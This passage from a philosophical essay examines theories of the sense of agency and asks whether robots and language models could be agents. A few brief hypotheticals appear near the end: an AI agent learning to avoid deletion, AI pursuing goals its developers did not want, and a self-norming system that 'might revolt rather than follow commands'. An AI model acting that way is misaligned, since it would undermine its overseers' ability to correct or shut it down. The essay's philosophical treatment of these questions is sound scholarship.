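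Neither theory explains why patients feel that somebody or something else is in control. Gallagher and Trigg (2016), in *Agency and Anxiety*, quote a patient who said a computer in his brain was steering him. They point out that a missing efference copy might explain the loss of agency but not why the movement feels alien. The same is true of a scheme that has become detached. They discuss proposals that something has been added to the experience, or that patients attend so closely to processes people normally ignore that these begin to seem foreign.

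### Copy and paste

Buhrmann and Di Paolo make another prediction, which they think separates their theory from the comparator model. Suppose someone has to copy and paste a long series of entries. At first they have to keep correcting themselves, so they should have a strong feeling of exerting control. As they become fluent, this should give way to a less intense feeling of being in control, at least until they get tired. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie had already distinguished these two feelings. Buhrmann and Di Paolo argue that the comparator model can't account for the distinction, because it implies only that the sense of agency gets stronger as predictions improve and errors shrink.

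However, the two predictions are compatible, because someone could feel more in control while feeling less exertion. A comparator theorist can also make Pacherie's distinction, by linking being in control to a match and exerting control to the amount of error the person has to correct. And almost any theory of skill implies that a repetitive task becomes less effortful with practice.

Experiments support the distinction between using control and feeling in control. Potts and Carlson (2019), in *Control used and control felt*, had people click on targets of four sizes, with radii from about 0.3 to 1.9 centimetres. After each block of eight trials, 49 participants reported what percentage of their total control they had used, and a separate group of 36 reported how much in control they had been. With smaller targets, people reported using more control but feeling less in control. A second experiment,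 which made the task harder by creating a conflict between responses, gave a similar result. But Potts and Carlson varied the task's difficulty, not the amount of practice, so they did not test the copy-and-paste prediction. A comparator theorist would also expect harder targets to produce more errors and more correction.

Other research is inconsistent on whether effort increases or decreases the sense of agency. Pizzolla, Marotta and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, review an experiment in which pulling on a resistance band increased the sense of agency, as measured by intentional binding. In other experiments, mental load lowered people's explicit ratings of agency, and tasks that felt harder reduced binding. Pizzolla and colleagues favour the explanation that expected effort feels like part of the plan, whereas unexpected effort undermines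 the sense of control. Buhrmann and Di Paolo could describe unexpected effort as a response to a breakdown. They would then expect the feeling of exertion to rise and the feeling of quiet control to fall, which a single rating of "agency" could not show.

The philosopher Philip Gerrans goes further and claims that the sense of agency arises mainly when control is "precarious", meaning that the action could easily go wrong, as when someone threads a needle or walks through a minefield. (Buhrmann and Di Paolo use "precarious" in a different sense.) Gerrans thinks the sense of agency disappears when automatic processes take over successfully. In a 2020 refinement of his view, the sense of agency requires both effort and success, so errors have to keep arising and the person has to keep reducing them.

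On this view, the experienced copy-and-paster should have little or no sense of agency, whereas Buhrmann and Di Paolo say that the feeling is only faint. They accept that fluent work may feel automatic, but insist that it never feels as if somebody else were in control. Sanneke de Haan and Thomas Fuchs describe a patient with schizophrenia who said of long hours at work that "my mind was totally away from my body, and I just worked". The patient reported detachment but not control by someone else, so the report fits either view. To decide between the views, researchers would have to tell a very faint feeling from none at all, but asking people about the feeling makes them reflect on what they are doing.

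### Is there such a feeling?

Some philosophers doubt that the feeling of agency exists. Hubert Dreyfus thought that people fully absorbed in a skilled activity have no experience of themselves at all. In his view, they start to monitor what they are doing only if their brain signals that something has gone wrong. Buhrmann and Di Paolo follow Dan Zahavi in replying that Dreyfus overlooks a possibility between conscious monitoring and no experience. Someone playing a game can experience it from their own point of view without thinking about themselves. The feeling of agency may be a feeling that nothing is in the way, which is still a feeling. This reply shows that Dreyfus's conclusion doesn't follow, though the conclusion could still be true.

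Thor Grünbaum's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the evidence. He argues that reports of a feeling of agency may reflect people's awareness of their intentions and of what they see. Gallagher and Trigg explain his point with an experiment in which people were asked whose hand they saw on a screen. Healthy participants mistook the experimenter's hand for their own about 30% of the time, and patients with a history of delusions of control or hallucinations did so 50% to 77% of the time. But every participant was moving a hand on every trial, so a constant feeling of agency produced by comparing motor signals would not explain why their answers varied. Gallagher and Trigg reply that the sense of agency also involves perceiving what one's action accomplishes. They thereby defend a broader sense of agency, but concede that the experiment does not isolate a feeling produced by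 motor control.

Bermúdez (2018), in *First Person Awareness of Agency*, allows that there may be a sense of agency but denies that it is a basic ingredient of experience. He objects that it is uninformative to say people judge that they are acting because they feel that they are acting, especially when experimenters detect the feeling by asking for the judgement. He considers whether the judgement could instead rest on awareness of more basic things: a movement, its goal, the intention behind it and one's control over it.

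Buhrmann and Di Paolo can accept much of this. They reply to Grünbaum that the feeling of agency need not be separable from intention, because it is implicit in the first-person character of intentional action. Their table also divides the experience into parts, including intention and control. They don't need an extra sensation of "mineness". But if all the parts are familiar, it is less clear what their theory explains that an account of intention and control does not.

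### Feeling and judgement at the keyboard

One way to avoid Bermúdez's circle is to measure the feeling without asking about it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, did this in an online game. Participants pressed either an arrow key, which set a direction, or the space bar, which made the computer choose one at random. A synthetic voice then said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way and won or lost them points. Participants estimated either the time from key press to voice or the time from voice to movement. The researchers took a shortened estimate as a sign of intentional binding and so of a feeling of agency. After every 18 rounds, participants also rated the extent to which they had caused the ghost's movement.

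The two measures gave different results. Among the 47 participants analysed, binding occurred between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. Their ratings, however, depended heavily on that choice. They mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had used the arrow keys, and that they had not when they had used the space bar. Didion and colleagues conclude that people judged themselves to be the cause of an outcome without feeling agency over it.

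That conclusion is a little too strong. The second interval began with the computer's voice, so it could not show whether people felt a link between their own key press and the ghost's movement. But if binding does measure the feeling of agency, the result is also a problem for Buhrmann and Di Paolo. Unlike a player who presses an arrow key and wins, a player who presses the space bar and loses points encounters something like a lacuna, because the key press works but the desired result does not follow. Their theory implies that the two players differ in their feeling of achievement, but the time estimates showed no difference.

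Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, draws on Buhrmann and Di Paolo to propose a different way of measuring users' agency. It would combine people's descriptions of their experience with brain recordings that indicate emotional engagement and voluntary attention. Hila wants to distinguish someone who has a chatbot write an essay and then edits it lightly from someone who asks it for ideas and writes the essay alone. Hila reports no experiment, and the proposal deliberately merges feeling with judgement, which Didion and colleagues found to diverge. It also fits Gerrans's view better than Buhrmann and Di Paolo's. The control they describe is easy to overlook, and a practised typist might have plenty of it while scoring low on emotional engagement and attention.

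### If the brain compares signals after all

Buhrmann and Di Paolo admit that the brain might satisfy the stability condition by comparing streams of neural signals, but they say the comparison would only be a means of satisfying it, and that other processes could also do so. A comparator theorist who wants to know what produces the feeling in human beings could agree. The two theories may then imply the same experience for a single smooth reach.

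Buhrmann and Di Paolo's account would differ from a simple comparison between goal and outcome if the feeling of agency depended on how well the action really fitted the world, whatever signals the person received. The evidence suggests that it doesn't. In experiments by Schreiner and colleagues, people whose stroke had missed still felt more responsible for the target's colour when it falsely turned green. Buhrmann and Di Paolo could reply that the green target is also part of the world, and is the next stage that normally follows a good stroke. But then the fit depends on what the person can see, and the simple comparison uses the same information.

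Buhrmann and Di Paolo differ more clearly from the comparator model in tracing the experience of initiating an action to that action's effects on the rest of the network of schemes. The comparator model deals with one action at a time. An experimenter could test this difference by training people to make two equally predictable key presses, one that always leads into a longer routine and one that is made on its own. If the enactive theory is right, people should have a stronger feeling of initiating the key press that begins the routine, even when the experimenter stops them before they can continue.

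### Can the feeling be mistaken?

Buhrmann and Di Paolo's central claim is that the feeling of agency is part of enacting a scheme, so it cannot occur without the enactment. They therefore hold that a person can have this feeling for a movement only if they are its agent, although their judgement of agency can be wrong.

But Buhrmann and Di Paolo also cite the helping hands experiment, in which people reported some control over another person's arms, as evidence against the comparator model. If the feeling of agency cannot be mistaken, those reports must have been judgements, so the experiment is not evidence against a theory of the feeling. Elsewhere in the paper, they list awareness of an action's effect as an aspect of the feeling and say that experimenters can induce it falsely. This objection is an inference from their text, not one made by a published critic.

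Their best reply draws on their suggestion that a person can select a scheme without moving, and that this may underlie the experience of agency in cases such as paralysis. Someone who hears "wave hello" while watching a pair of arms may select the waving scheme. They would have a genuine feeling of agency for what they had begun to do, and would be wrong only in connecting it to the arms in the mirror. An amputee who tries to move a phantom hand could be in the same position. This reply keeps the claim that the feeling is never mistaken, but it weakens the case against the comparator model. A person who has selected a scheme may also have issued a motor command, so there could be an efference copy after all.

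## What the account implies about agency in machines

Being an agent is different from having a sense of agency. But if Buhrmann and Di Paolo are right that only the agent of a movement can have a feeling of agency for it, a machine that is not an agent cannot have a sense of agency. It might still keep an accurate log of the emails it sent, which would resemble a judgement of agency without the feeling.

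The reverse inference, from agency to experience, is less secure. Buhrmann and Di Paolo cite Evan Thompson to support it, but in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2025), Thompson sees a gap between responding to what is good or bad for oneself and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. There is a plausible case that all living things feel, but if the gap is real, a machine could meet every condition for agency without feeling anything.

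### A missile with nothing at stake

The 2017 paper mentions machines only in passing. Apart from the thermostats and simple robots that compare signals without experiencing anything, its main example is a missile guidance system that O'Regan and Noë had described. As the missile homes in on an aeroplane, the system's view of the plane changes in regular ways with the missile's movements, and the system responds appropriately. O'Regan and Noë concluded that it has mastered the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking planes, although they did not think this was enough to make it conscious.

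Buhrmann and Di Paolo deny that a missile tracking a plane shows genuine mastery, because the missile is not a subject with norms of its own. If it misses, it fails by the standards of the people who launched it. Nothing is at stake for the missile itself, since tracking planes does not keep it in working order and a successful hit destroys it.

Some roboticists use prediction to give robots a functional sense of agency. Their robots learn how their motor commands usually change their sensor readings, then classify a movement as their own if the feedback matches the prediction. This implements the comparator model, and it can help a robot distinguish its own arm from someone else's. The thermostat argument applies to these robots too, but a roboticist who claims only a functional sense of agency can accept it. On Buhrmann and Di Paolo's theory, such a predictor could be one component of a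 genuine agent.

### Language models and the three conditions

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that such models fail two of the three conditions for agency, individuality and normativity, and partly fail the third, interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran helped develop the theory, but Di Paolo did not co-write this paper and may not share its conclusions.

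A language model is not an individual in the required sense because it does not produce or maintain itself. People build it, run it and power its computers. After training, conversations do not change the model, and the program carries them forward only by feeding their text back in as input. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the input as it is processed, the fixed operations that process it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

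Unlike human habits, a model's skills do not fade without use. A person's French gets rusty, but a model's French stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. Training is more like human habit, because what the model does in training can change what it will do later, and new training can overwrite old skills. But the developers choose the tasks and rewards, and the model does not normally do anything to keep its skills in practice.

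Language models fail the normativity condition for a related reason. Unlike a living agent, a language model does not have to act to keep existing, and its developers define the error that its training reduces. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that models can often find mistakes in an earlier answer when asked, but do not notice them unprompted. The second point is out of date, since models trained to reason step by step often catch their own errors midway. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because a system can find mistakes without having standards of its own, as a spell-checker does.

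One might object that people also get most of their norms from elsewhere. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, describe a view on which a system's aims can be its own even if evolution or a designer fixed them completely. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an agent can adopt outside norms, but they think it has to make them part of what it is trying to preserve. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper about language models, a goal that belongs to the web of interests and plans that make up the philosopher's identity. Working on the paper helps to maintain that identity, and they find nothing comparable in a language model.

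Interactional asymmetry is a matter of degree. A bare model responds only when prompted, but each piece of text it produces becomes input for the next, so it partly shapes its own later output. Developers strengthen this effect by giving models longer memories, ways of planning and of checking their output, tools such as web browsers, and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. With these extensions, more of the activity originates in the system, but Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that it is an agent, because there is no self-maintaining individual whose norms the activity serves.

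A robot controlled by such a model would have the sensorimotor loop that the model lacks on its own. It could move to get a better view of a cup and adjust its grip if the cup slipped. This would again increase the asymmetry, but would not by itself give the robot anything to lose.

### Tasks and actions

Barandiaran and Almendros thought it was too early to say whether language models with tools could operate even as if they were agents. At the time, such systems scored far below people in tests of how well they worked as agents. It is no longer in doubt that they can operate this way, since AI agents now often complete, without help, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

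On the enactive theory, this success does not make them agents. The three conditions concern how a system sustains itself and where its norms come from, not how much it can do. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, though it can do very little. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore distinguish actions from operations. An operation is a sequence of events that someone else can interpret as leading to an end state, whereas an agent defines its own actions. They use "task" for anything that can be described as either an action or an operation. If a person and an AI agent each book a flight, they complete the same task, but only the person performs an action.

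Barandiaran and Almendros also ask whether a system could efficiently complete multi-step tasks without genuine agency. If they are right about what agency is, the answer now appears to be yes. The success of today's systems is not evidence that they are agents and that the three conditions are too strict, because the theory never implied that machines without agency would perform badly. The dispute is partly about what "autonomous agent" means. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that if it just means an automatic system that efficiently carries out a series of tasks, language models with the right extensions may already qualify.

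Barandiaran and Almendros call systems like ChatGPT "interlocutor automata". The systems are automata because they can carry out complex operations without supervision but do not define their own identity and norms. They are interlocutors because they hold conversations and mediate between their users and the mass of human writing they learned from, which is why Barandiaran and Almendros also call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described such systems as agency without intelligence, but Barandiaran and Almendros think collective intelligence without agency is a more accurate description.

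Barandiaran and Almendros add that language models may alter the user's sense of agency. When a model keeps completing a writer's sentences, the writer may accept the text as theirs without having written all of it. They call this mixed form of agency "midtended", because the intention takes shape between the person and the machine. Buhrmann and Di Paolo's theory can accommodate such cases. A scheme already includes parts of the world, such as the baby's bottle, so a suggestion that fits smoothly into the writer's sentence could belong to the writer's scheme and feel like part of their activity.

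### Does an agent have to be alive?

The theory defines an agent by its organisation, not by what it is made of, and metabolism is not among the three conditions. This seems to allow a machine to be a sensorimotor agent without being alive. Buhrmann and Di Paolo do not discuss the possibility. They say that a person's biological identity constrains their sensorimotor identity without fully determining it. Habits can also shape the organism, for instance through diet and hygiene. They leave open exactly how the two identities are related.

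In a 2025 episode of the podcast Love & Philosophy, *Autonomy, Autopoiesis & the Enactive Approach with philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo*, Di Paolo said that "you need an organic body to then become a sensory motor agent" and that one must be a sensorimotor agent to interact socially. But he called this "chronology" and thought it less relevant than how these dimensions of a person later transform one another. For example, a person's job and urban environment affect their body chemistry and immune system.

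This could mean that sensorimotor agents have so far always developed from living bodies, or that they must. The word "chronology" suggests the weaker claim, but Di Paolo was talking about people, not machines. Years earlier, he and Hiroyuki Iizuka had suggested that artificial autonomy might be possible without a system that fully produces itself as a cell does. He still wants a more demanding notion of a body than a structure that may interact with the world. In the podcast he remarks that even a typewriter has a body in that sense.

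Buhrmann and Di Paolo attribute a minimal sentience, a feeling of being alive, to organisms, and the experience of owning one's actions to sensorimotor agents. If a sensorimotor agent could exist without being alive, a machine might feel that its actions were its own yet have no feeling of being alive. They could avoid this odd result by requiring sensorimotor agents to be alive, but they would then need to explain what metabolism contributes that a self-sustaining network of habits does not.

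### Building a self-sustaining machine

Researchers have modelled parts of the organisation that the theory requires. An early example was Bittorio, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Bittorio was a ring of cells, each either on or off, that repeatedly updated their states according to fixed rules (a type of model called a cellular automaton). Random disturbances from outside changed some of the cells, and odd and even sequences of disturbances sent the ring into different patterns. Varela, Thompson and Rosch took this as a simple case of a system interpreting its surroundings. But Bittorio could not affect its environment, so it failed the condition of asymmetry. It was not precarious either, since the cells remained in place whatever pattern they formed.

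Patterns in a cellular automaton are better candidates for individuals than the automaton itself. In the Game of Life, a glider is a small group of live cells that re-forms every few steps as it moves diagonally across a grid. It is precarious in the sense that a collision can destroy it. Randall Beer has used it as a toy model of a self-producing system. A glider cannot steer away from a collision, so it arguably has a simple individuality but does not regulate its interactions by any norm.

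Simulated robots add the missing loop between sensing and moving. In 2013, Miguel Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues studied a two-wheeled robot that moved towards a light. Its controller was a single equation for the relation between two oscillating signals. They recorded what the robot sensed as it moved freely, then played the recording to an identical robot whose movements had no effect on its input. The second robot's internal activity lost the pattern that the first had shown. Small amounts of noise made the second robot incoherent, whereas the first compensated by moving. The pattern therefore depended on the robot's own activity as well as on what it sensed. This supports the theory's assumption that a loop through the world can sustain patterns in a controller, though the study showed only a single pattern rather than a network of them.

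Egbert and Barandiaran's 2014 simulated robot could form habits. Its controller recorded previous combinations of sensing and moving and tended to repeat them. Patterns grew stronger with repetition and faded without it. Such a habit is precarious and helps sustain itself. It also has a simple norm, since some conditions allow it to continue and others do not. Still, Barandiaran regards a single habit as only a first approximation to sensorimotor agency, which requires a network of habits. Egbert's 2018 robot, with its adaptive structures, came closer to this.

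To meet the condition of individuality, a machine's activity would have to maintain the processes that make up the machine, and those processes would have to run down without that activity. A programmer could delete an AI agent whenever its score fell to zero, and the agent might become very good at avoiding deletion. It would still not meet the condition, because its processes would end only when the programmer's rule ended them.

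Sustaining itself does not make a system an agent either. In the podcast, Di Paolo describes two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. The interaction briefly sustains itself, although both want it to stop. He does not consider it an agent. Likewise, a loop between two programs that kept prompting each other would not be an agent just because it was hard to stop.

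### The living missile and the battery-powered robot

Degenaar and O'Regan think that enactive theorists should not tie perceptual experience to life. In their view, the missile lacks experience because it can do so little. Perceptual consciousness, they argue, requires a broad range of sensing capacities that the perceiver can use in many situations, including in planning and thought. Being alive may turn out to be necessary for developing these capacities without being part of them, just as scaffolding may be necessary for building a bridge.

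Degenaar and O'Regan compare two imaginary systems. One is a missile with a simple metabolism, which gets nutrients only if it guides itself successfully. The other is a robot that walks, talks, responds to people's moods and writes papers about the mystery of its own consciousness, but runs on batteries and cannot repair itself. A theory that makes metabolism essential to experience must say that the missile has experiences and the robot has none. Degenaar and O'Regan find the opposite more plausible. They argue that people learn what "conscious" means without knowing anything about metabolism, and that it would be strange to have to ask whether the robot has a metabolism before deciding whether it sees.

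Some enactive philosophers reply that this leaves out the meaning of what one perceives. In their view, things matter to a perceiver because it is a living body with needs. They add that an animal's being alive shows in its behaviour, so it is not a hidden ingredient. This reply explains why a list of sensing capacities may be incomplete, but it is less effective against the imaginary robot, whose behaviour would also suggest that things mattered to it.

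Buhrmann and Di Paolo's theory leads to different verdicts from those of either side. The living missile might count as a biological agent, but with only one skill it would hardly have a network of schemes. It would therefore have no sense of agency, though it might have the minimal sentience they attribute to organisms. For the robot, the answer would depend on whether its skills sustained one another and whether it acted to preserve them. Finding out would require observing what happened to its skills when they fell out of use and whether it did anything about it, since conversation would not settle the question. This is more informative than asking how the robot gets its energy, but two robots could still behave alike for a day while only one of them experienced its actions as its own.

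Degenaar and O'Regan wrote when most robots could do very little. Language models can now write papers about consciousness, but that alone would not lead them to attribute perceptual experience to a model, since their theory concerns perception. A robot that had wide-ranging senses and skills as well as fluent speech would be a harder case for the enactive view. Even then, they would be attributing perceptual experience to it, and whether it had a sense of agency would be a further question.

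### Purposes from outside

The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a position between calling AI systems automata and treating them as agents like any other. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that these currently come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. Shea thinks an AI system's purposes still come from outside when it starts pursuing goals that its developers did not want.

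Shea largely agrees with Barandiaran and Almendros about what current systems lack, but they disagree about whether a system that works towards an imposed purpose is acting. Shea's usage has the advantage of distinguishing an AI agent that books flights from a glacier, which has no purpose. Barandiaran and Almendros can draw the same distinction by calling the system's operations "purpose-structured", but they reserve "action" for something a system does by its own norms. The choice of word makes little difference to predicting what an AI agent will do, but it matters more to whether anything can be good or bad for the agent itself.

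Neither side thinks that only biology could provide such purposes. Shea sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop purposes of their own, but regards this as avoidable, since people could keep building more powerful tools while leaving living things as the only source of purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that new forms of digital agency may yet emerge, but suggest that the present lack of agency may be a safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms might revolt rather than follow commands.
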